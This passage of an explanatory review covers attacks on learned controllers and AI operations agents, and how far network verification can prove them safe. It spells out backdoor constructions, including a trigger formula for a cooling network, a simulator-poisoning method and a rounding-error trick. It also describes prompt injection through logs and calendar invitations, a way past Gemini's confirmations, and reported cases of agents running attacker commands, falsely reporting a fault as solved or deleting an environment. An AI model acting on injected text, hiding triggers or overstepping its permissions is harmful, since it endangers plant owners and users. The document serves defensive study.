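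Conventional industrial computers control each stage of SWaT, according to *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024). The SWaT experiments therefore show that digital attacks can have physical effects, but they don't show how a learned controller would respond. The experiments on batteries, voltages and turbines tested learned controllers only in simulation, so none of these studies attacked a learned controller on a real plant with false readings. The basic mechanism should carry over to a real plant, because the controller receives only numbers in either case. The amount of harm may differ, since a real plant has alarms, physical delays and protective equipment that many simulations leave out.

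Physics can also limit an attacker. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection* tests neural networks that detect attacks by learning how SWaT's measurements normally change together. When the researchers altered known attacks to escape detection, some no longer had the intended physical effect. An attacker who falsifies a tank level while keeping other measurements consistent with it may therefore have to do less harm. However, the tests covered only attacks in an existing dataset and used a model to predict how the plant would respond.

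An attacker must also reach the sensors first. *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) models an attack on a building's temperature sensors that requires breaking into other devices beforehand, such as a network camera, a smart thermostat or a staff computer. Broda-Milian and colleagues point out that two communication protocols used in energy systems let someone already on the local network read and change sensor data on its way to the controller. Changing the data takes less access than changing the controller, and the false readings can hide the cause of a resulting failure.

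### Faults planted in the network itself

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network. The network behaves normally until it receives a chosen input, the trigger, and then produces the output the attacker wants. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey of AI in machines that act physically, describes two main ways to plant one. The attacker can interfere with the training process or add altered examples to the training data.

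A small change to the cooling network shows why testing may miss a backdoor. Suppose someone adds this term to the formula for u:

−240·[ReLU(x − 3) − 2·ReLU(x − 3.05) + ReLU(x − 3.1)]

The expression in brackets is zero for readings up to 28 °C and from 28.1 °C upwards. Between 28 and 28.1 °C, it rises to 0.05 and falls back to zero. At 28.05 °C, the term therefore cuts the output from 12.05 kW to 0.05 kW. A tester who tried every tenth of a degree from 20 to 30 °C would see the same outputs as without the term.

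An attacker could then make the thermometer show 28.05 °C. The original network would cool at full power, but the altered one would provide almost no cooling, and the room would warm from 25 to 32 °C in about nine minutes. The unusually large weights would reveal the change in a formula this short, but an engineer could easily overlook a similar change in a network with millions of weights.

Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested a similar idea on a simulated two-wheeled robot. They added a small second network that multiplied the speed of both wheels. The multiplier stayed close to 1 until the robot entered a square 20 cm across near its charging station. Inside the square, it fell to about 0 in one version, stopping the robot just short of the charger, and rose to 10 in the other, making the robot accelerate suddenly.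 The robot's position triggers the attack, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with a sensor. Younesi and colleagues assume that the attacker inserts the second network after training, for example through a malicious software update.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, planted backdoors during training. In their attack, the developer of a simulator alters it before other people use it to train their controllers. The simulator occasionally adds a trigger to what the controller observes. If the controller responds with the attacker's chosen action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for a while. These usually earn low scores, so the controller learns to take the attacker's action when the trigger appears. The attacker never has to see or change the scores.

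In three simulated movement tasks, the trigger appeared in about 1% of training steps. Afterwards, when the trigger appeared, the controllers took an action close to the attacker's choice 92 to 99% of the time. Without the trigger, they performed about as well as controllers trained in an unaltered simulator.

Rathbun and colleagues also transferred two of their controllers to real robots. The first robot normally avoided another robot at an intersection, but accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present. The second normally carried a ball to a table, but with the trigger it turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These tests were only demonstrations, as the success rates come from simulation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports another backdoor that worked on a real robot, triggered by a printable pattern.

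In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) planted backdoors in neural networks that detect and locate faults in electrical systems. Their attack succeeded with 10% of the training data altered. If a sound controller relies on such a detector to decide when to disconnect a line or reroute power, a false result could still cause it to take the wrong action.

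Meta and Yokogawa both trained controllers in simulators. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with those simulators, but the work by Rathbun and colleagues means that a plant owner needs to know where a simulator came from as well as how accurate it is. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they warn that inspection may miss an attack disguised as the random variation that developers often add on purpose. Some existing defences look for triggers by comparing new inputs with clean training data, which someone who trained a controller in a malicious simulator doesn't have.

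## Can the agents that run computer systems be misled by their own logs?

They can, and misleading them often takes less access than falsifying a thermometer's readings. An attacker may need only a web browser to put text into a website's logs, because websites commonly record failed requests. Operations agents read those logs to decide what to repair, so false text in them can lead to a harmful repair.

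### One incident, from alert to repair

Suppose the servers in the example server room run an online shop. Other programs connect to the shop's payment program through a numbered port, and an update sets the wrong number. Payments start failing, and monitoring software alerts the operations agent after counting more than 100 errors in a minute. The agent requests metrics, logs and traces, a few at a time, and finds repeated failed connections to the payment program. It concludes that the port number is wrong and proposes restoring the old one. An engineer or an automated program then makes the change.

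Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe this cycle in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* as common to the many agents that companies and researchers have built. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds a stage of learning from the incident and notes that the stages often happen out of order.

The payment program writes some of what the agent reads, such as times and error codes, and outsiders write the rest. After a failed login, a program typically records the username entered. After a request for a missing page, it records the address requested and the name the visitor's browser gave for itself. These details help engineers explain errors, but someone can enter a whole sentence as a username. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives further examples from cloud storage, where customers name the stored files, and argues that designers should assume an adversary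 wrote part of the telemetry.

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text. Indirect prompt injection means placing misleading text where the model will later read it.

### A false diagnosis in the logs

Pasquini and colleagues tested how well an outsider could mislead these agents through their logs. The attacker could use only the target's public website. They had no account with special rights, could not edit the logs directly, and did not know which agent or language model the target used.

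The attack software sends requests that are likely to fail and fills them with prepared text that gives a plausible but false explanation of the errors, followed by a repair that would weaken the system. On a test social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 telemetry records. The failed requests also set off the alert that starts the agent.

The researchers used three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking system), two designs of agent, two language models and three harmful repairs. One repair added a source of malicious software, another replaced a program with an older version with known security flaws, and the third weakened a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

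| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Design of agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Language model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Older version 93%, malicious source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The hotel system was hardest to attack because it recorded outsiders' text only as part of web addresses, in an encoded form that garbled it. In a further test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert, and the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

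A trial counted as a successful attack if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Another language model compared the two, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand. If an engineer has to carry out the repair, they could still reject it, but the study did not test how often engineers would.

### Why the false explanation worked

Ten standard prompt injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, all failed against the combination that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of those trials, the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures.

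A false diagnosis is harder to recognise because it looks like what the agent was asked to find, a cause and a repair. The attacker has also produced the evidence for it. If the text attributes a flood of "page not found" errors to an outdated server program, the agent can check the metrics and find that the errors are real. Installing an older version is also a common repair after a bad update, which may be why the attack worked best when it proposed this.

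Agents sometimes made the attacker's false story more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the server program, which the attacker had never mentioned, and added it to the explanation. An engineer reading that explanation would see correct details that an outsider should not know.

Software that scans for prompt injections helped little. Detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all the false diagnoses, and a third detector caught 15%.

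### Removing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues then built a defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces text that outsiders can write, without judging whether it is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, the defence sends the application many requests containing a unique marker word and searches the telemetry for it. An outsider can write to any part of a record where the marker appears. The software makes a template for each record that contains the marker. During operation, it replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label, so a false diagnosis in the username field reaches the agent as something like "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can still read the original.

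When the researchers repeated their attacks against the protected agents, none succeeded. With no attacker, the defence made little difference to the agent's success rate, though the agent failed about half the time either way. Across 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, each run three times, it succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it.

The defence covers only the places where its search finds that outsiders can write. If the marker never reaches some rarely used page, that page's records have no template. A language model writes many of the templates, and the researchers recommend that people check them. Some telemetry may have too little structure for any template. The defence also doesn't stop text that arrives by another route, such as a tampered tool. If a customer's strange input caused the fault, the label hides that input, which would have been a clue to the cause.

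*Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends a milder version of the same idea, which separates the fields that the cloud provider writes from those that customers supply, limits the length of the customers' text, and marks that text as data before the model reads it. This keeps more information but relies on the model to treat the marked text as data. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested such markings on a model that reads security logs and only gives advice. The injected text worked 26.6% of the time on average with no defence, and 11.8% with the strongest of three defences. These averages include kinds of text that almost never worked. Even with the strongest defence, text that imitated the structure of a log spoiled 38% of the model's incident summaries, usually by leading it to omit or play down the attack.

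### Newer models and newer attacks

Models differ widely in how easily log text misleads them. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) had eight models investigate faults in a cloud system, using tools that appeared to run commands but only recorded them. Each model was tested on 32 poisoned log records, five times per record. Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. With an added instruction not to carry out repairs, every model except Llama issued the command in less than 2% of trials.

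A low attack success rate may still be too high, because an attacker can send many requests. If each attempt independently has an 8.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.912²⁵, or about 90%. Even if none of 160 trials succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 2.3%.

Shah's texts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that in August 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated attacks through three widely used services that record errors and blocked traffic. In one, a firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded it word for word. When an analyst asked the coding agent Claude Code to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the record, redirected the organisation's web address to the attacker and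 reported the problem as solved. The attack worked nine times out of ten. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI agent attack another, using each refusal to find wording that the target would accept.

Tenet sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them look serious. But the result fits the wider research. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and found no tested defence that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

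### From calendar invitations to open windows

The same weakness affects physical devices when a language model controls them. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant by sending its user a calendar invitation with instructions in the title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user later typed an ordinary reply such as "thanks", Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights in a real flat. The attacker needed only the user's email address.

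Google had designed Gemini so that the part reading the calendar could not directly start the part controlling the home. The injected text bypassed this restriction because its instructions took effect only when the user sent their next message.

Google had also restricted which devices Gemini could operate. According to a notice quoted in Willison (2024), it could control lights, heating and window coverings but could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras. Such a list does not protect devices it leaves out, such as connected windows, which Nassi and colleagues point out a burglar could climb through.

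The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring the user's confirmation for more of the sensitive actions, including device control, and by improving its filters for suspicious links and injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks and many variations to check that the changes worked.

Later that year, a researcher at SafeBreach, the company where Yair works, found a way past the confirmations. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes the attack, in which the injected text arrived this time in a message notification. The text made the voice assistant ask, in a language the user didn't understand, for permission to open the window, and then ask a harmless question in English. When the user said "yes" to the English question, the system treated this as consent to open the window. Google confirmed in November 2025 that an improved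 filter stopped the attack.

The confirmation failed because the attacker could influence the wording of the question. If ordinary software had displayed a fixed message naming the window and the action, text in a notification could not have changed it, though people might still not read such a message carefully.

### Damage without an attacker

In December 2025, a cost-tracking service of Amazon Web Services was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* summarises reports that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that staff gave such tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers involved had not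 needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have. The newspaper also described a second incident involving another Amazon agent.

Amazon rejects this account. It calls the outage a user error caused by a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited, with no effect on computing, storage or databases, and denies that a second event affected its cloud service. It has since started requiring a colleague's review for access to production systems.

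In both accounts, excessive permissions were part of the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an organisation that trusts an experienced engineer with a powerful role does not need to give an agent all of that role's permissions.

Shah's experiment suggests that such mistakes are not rare for some models. It included ten harmless records with no injected text, some of them reports of incidents staff had already resolved. Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 44% of trials on these records, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. A model that treats an old report as a list of things to do can cause an outage without an attacker.

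### Why certificates for numbers don't carry over to text

The robustness certificate for the cooling network covers a range of thermometer readings, which makes sense because nearby temperatures mean nearly the same thing. Text has no comparable measure of distance. Removing the word "not" from "do not delete the database" barely changes the wording but reverses the meaning. A certificate could cover a restricted set of edits, such as replacing words with listed synonyms, but it would not cover the attackers described here, who write whole sentences of their own.

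The calculation is also harder for text. The cooling network's proof was short because its output follows a straight line between 24 and 26 °C. There is no such line between one sentence and another, and there are too many possible texts to check one by one. A 200-character field with 95 possible characters in each position can hold 95²⁰⁰ different texts, or about 10³⁹⁵.

Even with unlimited computing power, it would be unclear what to prove. Whether a network's output stays between 6 and 10 kW depends only on the network, but whether an agent chooses the right repair also depends on what happened in the computer system. An engineer's honest note and an attacker's lie can contain exactly the same words. The agent would need to know who wrote them to tell the two apart, so no analysis of the model's response to those words can establish that it will be right.

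### Limiting what the agent can do

A guarantee about actions is much easier to obtain. Software can keep a cooling command within its limits whatever the thermometer reads. Similarly, if an agent's account has no right to delete databases and the agent cannot obtain that right, no log entry can make it delete one, whichever language model it uses. An engineer can check this by examining the account's permissions and the software that enforces them.

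Shah proposes a rule for each type of command, enforced by software outside the model. The table's middle columns list the likely consequences.

| Type of action | What false log text could cause | Can operators undo it? | Shah's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and settings | A wrong diagnosis | Yes, if they notice | Allow |
| Changing the system, for example a setting | An outage or weaker security | Usually, if they kept the old version | Ask a person first |
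| Running arbitrary commands | The attacker's program runs inside the system | Only partly, as removing it does not recover stolen data | Block |
| Changing access rights | The attacker gains control of more of the system | Only partly, for the same reason | Block |

These rules would have stopped most of the attacks in Shah's experiment whether or not the model recognised them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for agents that set up cloud systems. It gives each agent its own identity and narrow permissions, isolates it and limits how often it can retry. In tests, every run ended in either a verified installation or a recorded failure.

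Limiting an agent's permissions does not make its decisions correct. An agent that can only read may still report a real attack as harmless, as in the study by Pandey and Bhujang. If it can also send emails, which Microsoft's agent can do without approval, it might pass on secrets it has read. Repeating a permitted action can also do harm. Suppose restarting the payment program takes two minutes. An agent with no limit on restarts could keep the program out of service all day, but a limit of three restarts in any hour caps the time lost to restarts at six minutes an hour, whatever the logs contain.

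A misconfigured limit gives no protection, as Amazon's explanation of its outage illustrates. Organisations can reduce this risk by trying forbidden actions from the agent's account and checking that the system refuses them.

Nassi and colleagues also recommend telling users what an assistant has done and giving them a button to reverse it. This works for a changed setting if the system saved the old value somewhere the agent cannot alter. Restoring deleted data requires a backup with the same protection and can take hours. Some effects cannot be reversed. If an assistant opens a window, someone may climb in before the user finds out and closes it remotely.

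## What can be proved about a neural network before it is used?

Verifiers can now often prove in seconds that a small network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. They can also handle some very large networks if the set of inputs is narrow enough. But most proofs apply to a calculation without rounding errors, and an attacker may send inputs outside the stated set.

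### Bounding the output of the cooling network

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. One such property is the claim that the cooling network in the example server room sets at least 7.5 kW for every thermometer reading of 26 ± 1 °C.

The simplest method of proof is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For these readings, x lies between 0 and 2. The hidden layer computes x + 1, which lies between 1 and 3, and x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and narrows the second to between 0 and 1. The output is 6 plus twice the first value, minus the second, so it is at least 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 kW and at most 6 + 6 − 0 = 12 kW.

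The true range is 8 to 11 kW. An output of 7 kW would need the first hidden value to be at its lowest, which happens at 25 °C, and the second to be at its highest, which needs 27 °C. Interval bounds ignore that both values come from the same reading. The claim of at least 7.5 kW is true, but this calculation cannot prove it.

Branch-and-bound handles such cases by splitting the problem. If the verifier splits the range at x = 1, the second hidden value is always zero in the lower half, and the output lies between 8 and 10 kW. In the upper half, the output lies between 9 and 12 kW. Both halves satisfy the claim, so the verifier has proved it. The lower bound for the whole range has also risen to 8 kW. If the bounds for one half had failed to prove the claim, the verifier would have split that half again or searched it for a reading that breaks the claim.

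Better verifiers need fewer splits because they bound each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Between x = 0 and x = 2, ReLU(x − 1) is never more than x/2. The output is therefore at least 6 + 2(x + 1) − x/2 = 8 + 1.5x, which is never below 8 kW. ReLU(x − 1) is also never less than x − 1, so the output is at most 9 + x, or 11 kW. These bounds are exact without any split, but a wider range of readings can still require one:

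| Method | Output for 25 to 27 °C | Output for 22 to 28 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 7 to 12 kW | 4 to 14 kW |
| Straight-line bounds | 8 to 11 kW | 5.33 to 12 kW |
| Straight-line bounds after a split at 24 °C | Not needed | 6 to 12 kW |
| True range | 8 to 11 kW | 6 to 12 kW |

Attempting such a proof can also reveal a backdoor that testing misses, like the one at 28.05 °C in the altered cooling formula. The original network sets at least 11 kW for every reading from 27 to 30 °C. A complete verifier checking the altered formula for this property would return a reading near 28.05 °C that violates it.

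### Why an exact answer can take so long

Each split can double the number of cases. If n ReLUs could each be on (passing their input through) or off (giving zero), there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) credits Katz and colleagues (2017) with showing that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Once it is known which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear formula, and any counterexample with that combination is easy to find. The hard part is finding a combination that allows a counterexample, or showing that none does.

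Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why verification is difficult. In 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and the aim is to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(C − A − B) equals 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network adds up one such term per condition, and the total is zero only if all the conditions hold. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also make this total zero, so a second output adds up a penalty for each variable, ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both totals zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was always fast could solve every such puzzle quickly.

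Ordinary verification problems are usually much easier than this worst case. Over a small set of inputs, bounds often show that most ReLUs are always on or always off. Between 25 and 27 °C, for example, the first ReLU in the cooling network is always on, so only the second could need a split.

### Proof by sampling

Randomised smoothing avoids this search but leaves a small chance of error. It is simplest to apply to a classifier, a network that chooses between categories, such as one that reads 100 thermometers and answers "normal" or "fault". The software makes many copies of the readings, adds random noise to each copy, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original readings has a limited effect on the share of noisy copies that produce each answer, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

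Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of change that the answer is certain to withstand, apart from sampling error:

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the share of copies giving the most common answer, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the share giving the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 °C and p₁ is 99%, r is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16 °C.

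This radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts all 100 thermometers by 0.1 °C, this comes to √(100 × 0.01) = 1 °C, which is within the radius. The certificate therefore covers this kind of small, coordinated error, which a test with random noise would almost certainly miss. It does not cover a single thermometer that reads 3 °C low.

Larger radii soon require far more noisy copies. If the network gives the same answer for all 688 copies, an engineer can be 99.9% confident that it would give that answer for at least 99% of all possible noisy copies. Doubling the radius with the same noise raises the required share to 99.9998% and the number of copies to about 4.2 million. More noise would also increase the radius, but it makes the readings harder to classify. The method works with almost any type of network, and the copies can be processed in parallel.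 However, the certificate applies to the majority vote, so the plant must use that vote rather than the original network's single answer.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data so that the network learns to handle them. It helped the wind-turbine controller of Quick and colleagues, but it provides only empirical robustness. Cullen and colleagues describe how it countered single-step attacks until researchers developed multi-step attacks that defeated it, and how researchers then broke the next defence as well.

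Certified training instead calculates bounds on the network's output during training and penalises the worst value within them. This favours networks with tight bounds, though these sometimes perform worse. For example, removing the second ReLU from the cooling network leaves u = 6 + 2·ReLU(x + 1). For temperatures from 25 to 27 °C, its interval bounds are 8 to 12 kW, the same as its true range. But at 27 °C it sets 12 kW where the original sets 11 kW, so it uses more energy.

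The loss of accuracy that comes with provable robustness is clearest in image recognition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks with certified training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values from 0 to 255. One network, trained to withstand a change of up to 2 in every value, classified 83.5% of unaltered photographs correctly. For 66.0% of all the photographs, a verifier proved that the network's answer stayed correct under any such change. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

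A wider network was slightly more accurate in the first case, at 85.4%, but the verifier could certify only 60.3% of the photographs. It ran out of time on another 14.3%, even with 1,000 seconds per photograph. The certified share therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

Another approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. The cooling network's constant is 2 kW per °C, its steepest slope, so an error of 0.5 °C in a reading can change the cooling by at most 1 kW. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a quick upper bound on the network's constant. For this network, the bound is √2 × √5, or about 3.2, which is safe but too high. The overestimate tends to grow with the number of layers.

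*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem by building networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The largest network has 2 billion adjustable numbers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many categories, it classified 57.0% correctly and had certified correct answers for 41.2%, covering changes with a total size of up to 36/255, where each brightness value runs from 0 to 1. For a network trained for a total size of 1, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%.

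Networks can now be certified with less loss of accuracy than before. A network by Hu and colleagues, trained with extra synthetic images, reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy, compared with 87.2% and 78.3% for the best earlier network in their comparison. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that accuracy and certified robustness may not fundamentally conflict. But the certified changes are still tiny. A total change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, alters each value by less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. A controller with a few sensors may lose less performance than an image classifier, but these results cannot show how much.

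### How verifiers performed in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it reaches no result, but loses 150 for an incorrect result. The organisers run all the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost.

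Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, and α,β-CROWN won. It combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came a close second with 3,108. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also ranked α,β-CROWN first, but among only seven tools.

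The table includes the problems closest to physical control and two image benchmarks. "Solved" includes cases where a counterexample was found, which means the network needs fixing.

| Network's task | Adjustable numbers | Property to check | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a simulated drone | 275 | A Lyapunov condition, used in proofs that a machine settles at its target | 80 of 80 |
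| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Suitable advice across ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the best power flows in an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | Limits on power balance, lines, generators and voltages nearly met when loads change | 68 of 69 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in range or moves in the right direction when inputs change | 62 of 62 |
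| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer when every value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying larger photographs with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Correct answer when between one pixel and the whole image changes | 18 of 18 |

The results for equipment life are the most reassuring, because seven tools solved every problem, proving 45 properties and disproving 17. In some of these problems, between 2 and 16 inputs changed by 5 to 40%, which is a substantial range for a sensor. On the drone controller, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved everything, and the next best tool solved 11%. On power flows, the third-best tool solved 70%. An engineer's chance of getting an answer may therefore depend heavily on which verifier they use.

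These benchmarks also simplify the real systems. The drone problems replace the drone's physics with a small neural network, and the changes to the electricity loads do not exactly follow physical laws. Benchmark organisers also choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, so the shares in the table do not predict how many properties a verifier could settle for a new plant.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGGNet-16 problems. Some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change, and Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the pixel changes were. In the transformer problems, all 3,072 input values could change at once. Transformers also multiply together values that depend on the input, which is harder to bound than ReLU.

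The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the photographs for which an attack succeeded, so the benchmark might not expose a verifier that wrongly approved everything. The winner's 62% is a safer guide. Even these transformers are extremely small. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the language models in Shah's experiment with poisoned logs, has 70 billion adjustable numbers, about 900,000 times as many.

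Verifiers can contain bugs too. The organisers recorded an incorrect result or a missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. Using two independent verifiers reduces this risk. It would be better for each verifier to output a proof that a simpler program can check, which the organisers hope to require eventually.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In the common single-precision format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while double precision gives 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and that order may vary between runs on hardware that performs many operations at once.

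An attacker can exploit this. Suppose someone adds the following term to the formula for the cooling power:

−12 · [1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴)]

In exact arithmetic the added term is zero, so a proof about the original network also holds for the altered one. But on a single-precision controller that calculates from left to right, the term removes 12 kW of cooling. Starting at 25 °C, the room would reach 32 °C in under 11 minutes. Tests in double precision on an office computer would not detect the problem.

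Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that is triggered by the precision or order of the calculations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Their results show what a malicious supplier could do, but not how often rounding invalidates a proof about a network that nobody has tampered with.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both normally trained and deliberately altered networks. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search using changes of the usual sizes found none for real test images. Murray then altered the networks by adding a huge constant in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. The classifier of handwritten digits remained 98.3% accurate, but 24 of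 its 9,549 certificates were false. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, 370 were false, or 7.9%. The search may have missed others.

Murray's method calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and requires that much extra margin before issuing a certificate. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and took milliseconds per input. It certified almost as many inputs as before on all the networks except the CIFAR-10 classifier, where further measurements recovered most of the lost certificates. A proof-checking program has confirmed the mathematics, but not the software that applies it.

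*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the standard file formats for networks leave out details of the calculation that a verifier would need, so some researchers verify the finished program code instead. This should be easier for a small controller that always performs the same operations in the same order on one chip than for a large network on graphics processors. Szász and colleagues also mention that fixed-point arithmetic, which gives every value a set number of decimal or binary places, can keep rounding errors within known bounds.

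### Small certified changes and large false readings

A verifier can prove how a network responds to readings near the one it receives, but the proof doesn't establish that the reading is accurate. For example, a verifier can prove that the cooling network sets between 6 and 7 kW for any reading within 0.5 °C of 24 °C. If an attacker fixes the reading at 24 °C while the room heats up to 31 °C, the proof remains valid, but the room still overheats.

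Cullen and colleagues question how much security certificates provide. A classifier's certificate gives a distance from the input within which the answer cannot change, but an attacked input can also have a certificate for the wrong answer. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for weaknesses, and that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protection. They call the likely result "security theater". By contrast, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* treats resistance to small input changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses and argues that certificates are valuable because they end the cycle of new defences and new attacks.

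Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different attackers. A certificate for small changes is useful if something else prevents large ones. Suppose the server room has a second thermometer that the attacker cannot reach, and an alarm sounds whenever the two differ by more than 1 °C. The attacker can then shift the first reading by at most 1 °C without setting off the alarm. The network's Lipschitz constant is 2 kW per °C, so this shift can change its output by at most 2 kW. Without the second thermometer, the engineer has no reason to assume that the attacker will stop at 1 °C.

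An engineer can also prove a property for every possible reading, so that it holds whichever one the attacker sends. The cooling network's minimum of 6 kW holds for every reading, but it is too low to keep the room safe when the servers produce 8 kW of heat. To guarantee safety at that load, the engineer would have to raise the minimum to 8 kW and accept a colder room whenever the servers produced less heat.

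Proofs that cover all possible inputs are most practical for networks that read few values. The network that Zhan and colleagues used in a Chinese data centre reads about 80. Splitting each value's range in half would give 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. A verifier would need bounds on the network's output that are tight enough to settle most of these combinations together, but the bounds usually get looser as the ranges get wider.

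## Does a proof about the network make the whole system safe?

A proof about the network does not make the whole system safe, because it covers only the network's outputs, and harm depends on what those outputs do over time to the plant, the physical system being controlled. A closed-loop guarantee covers the network and the plant together. Researchers have proved such guarantees for small controllers and simple plant models. Each guarantee depends on assumptions about the plant, its starting state and its disturbances, and an attacker or an ordinary fault can make any of those assumptions false.

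### Robust networks in unsafe plants, and the reverse

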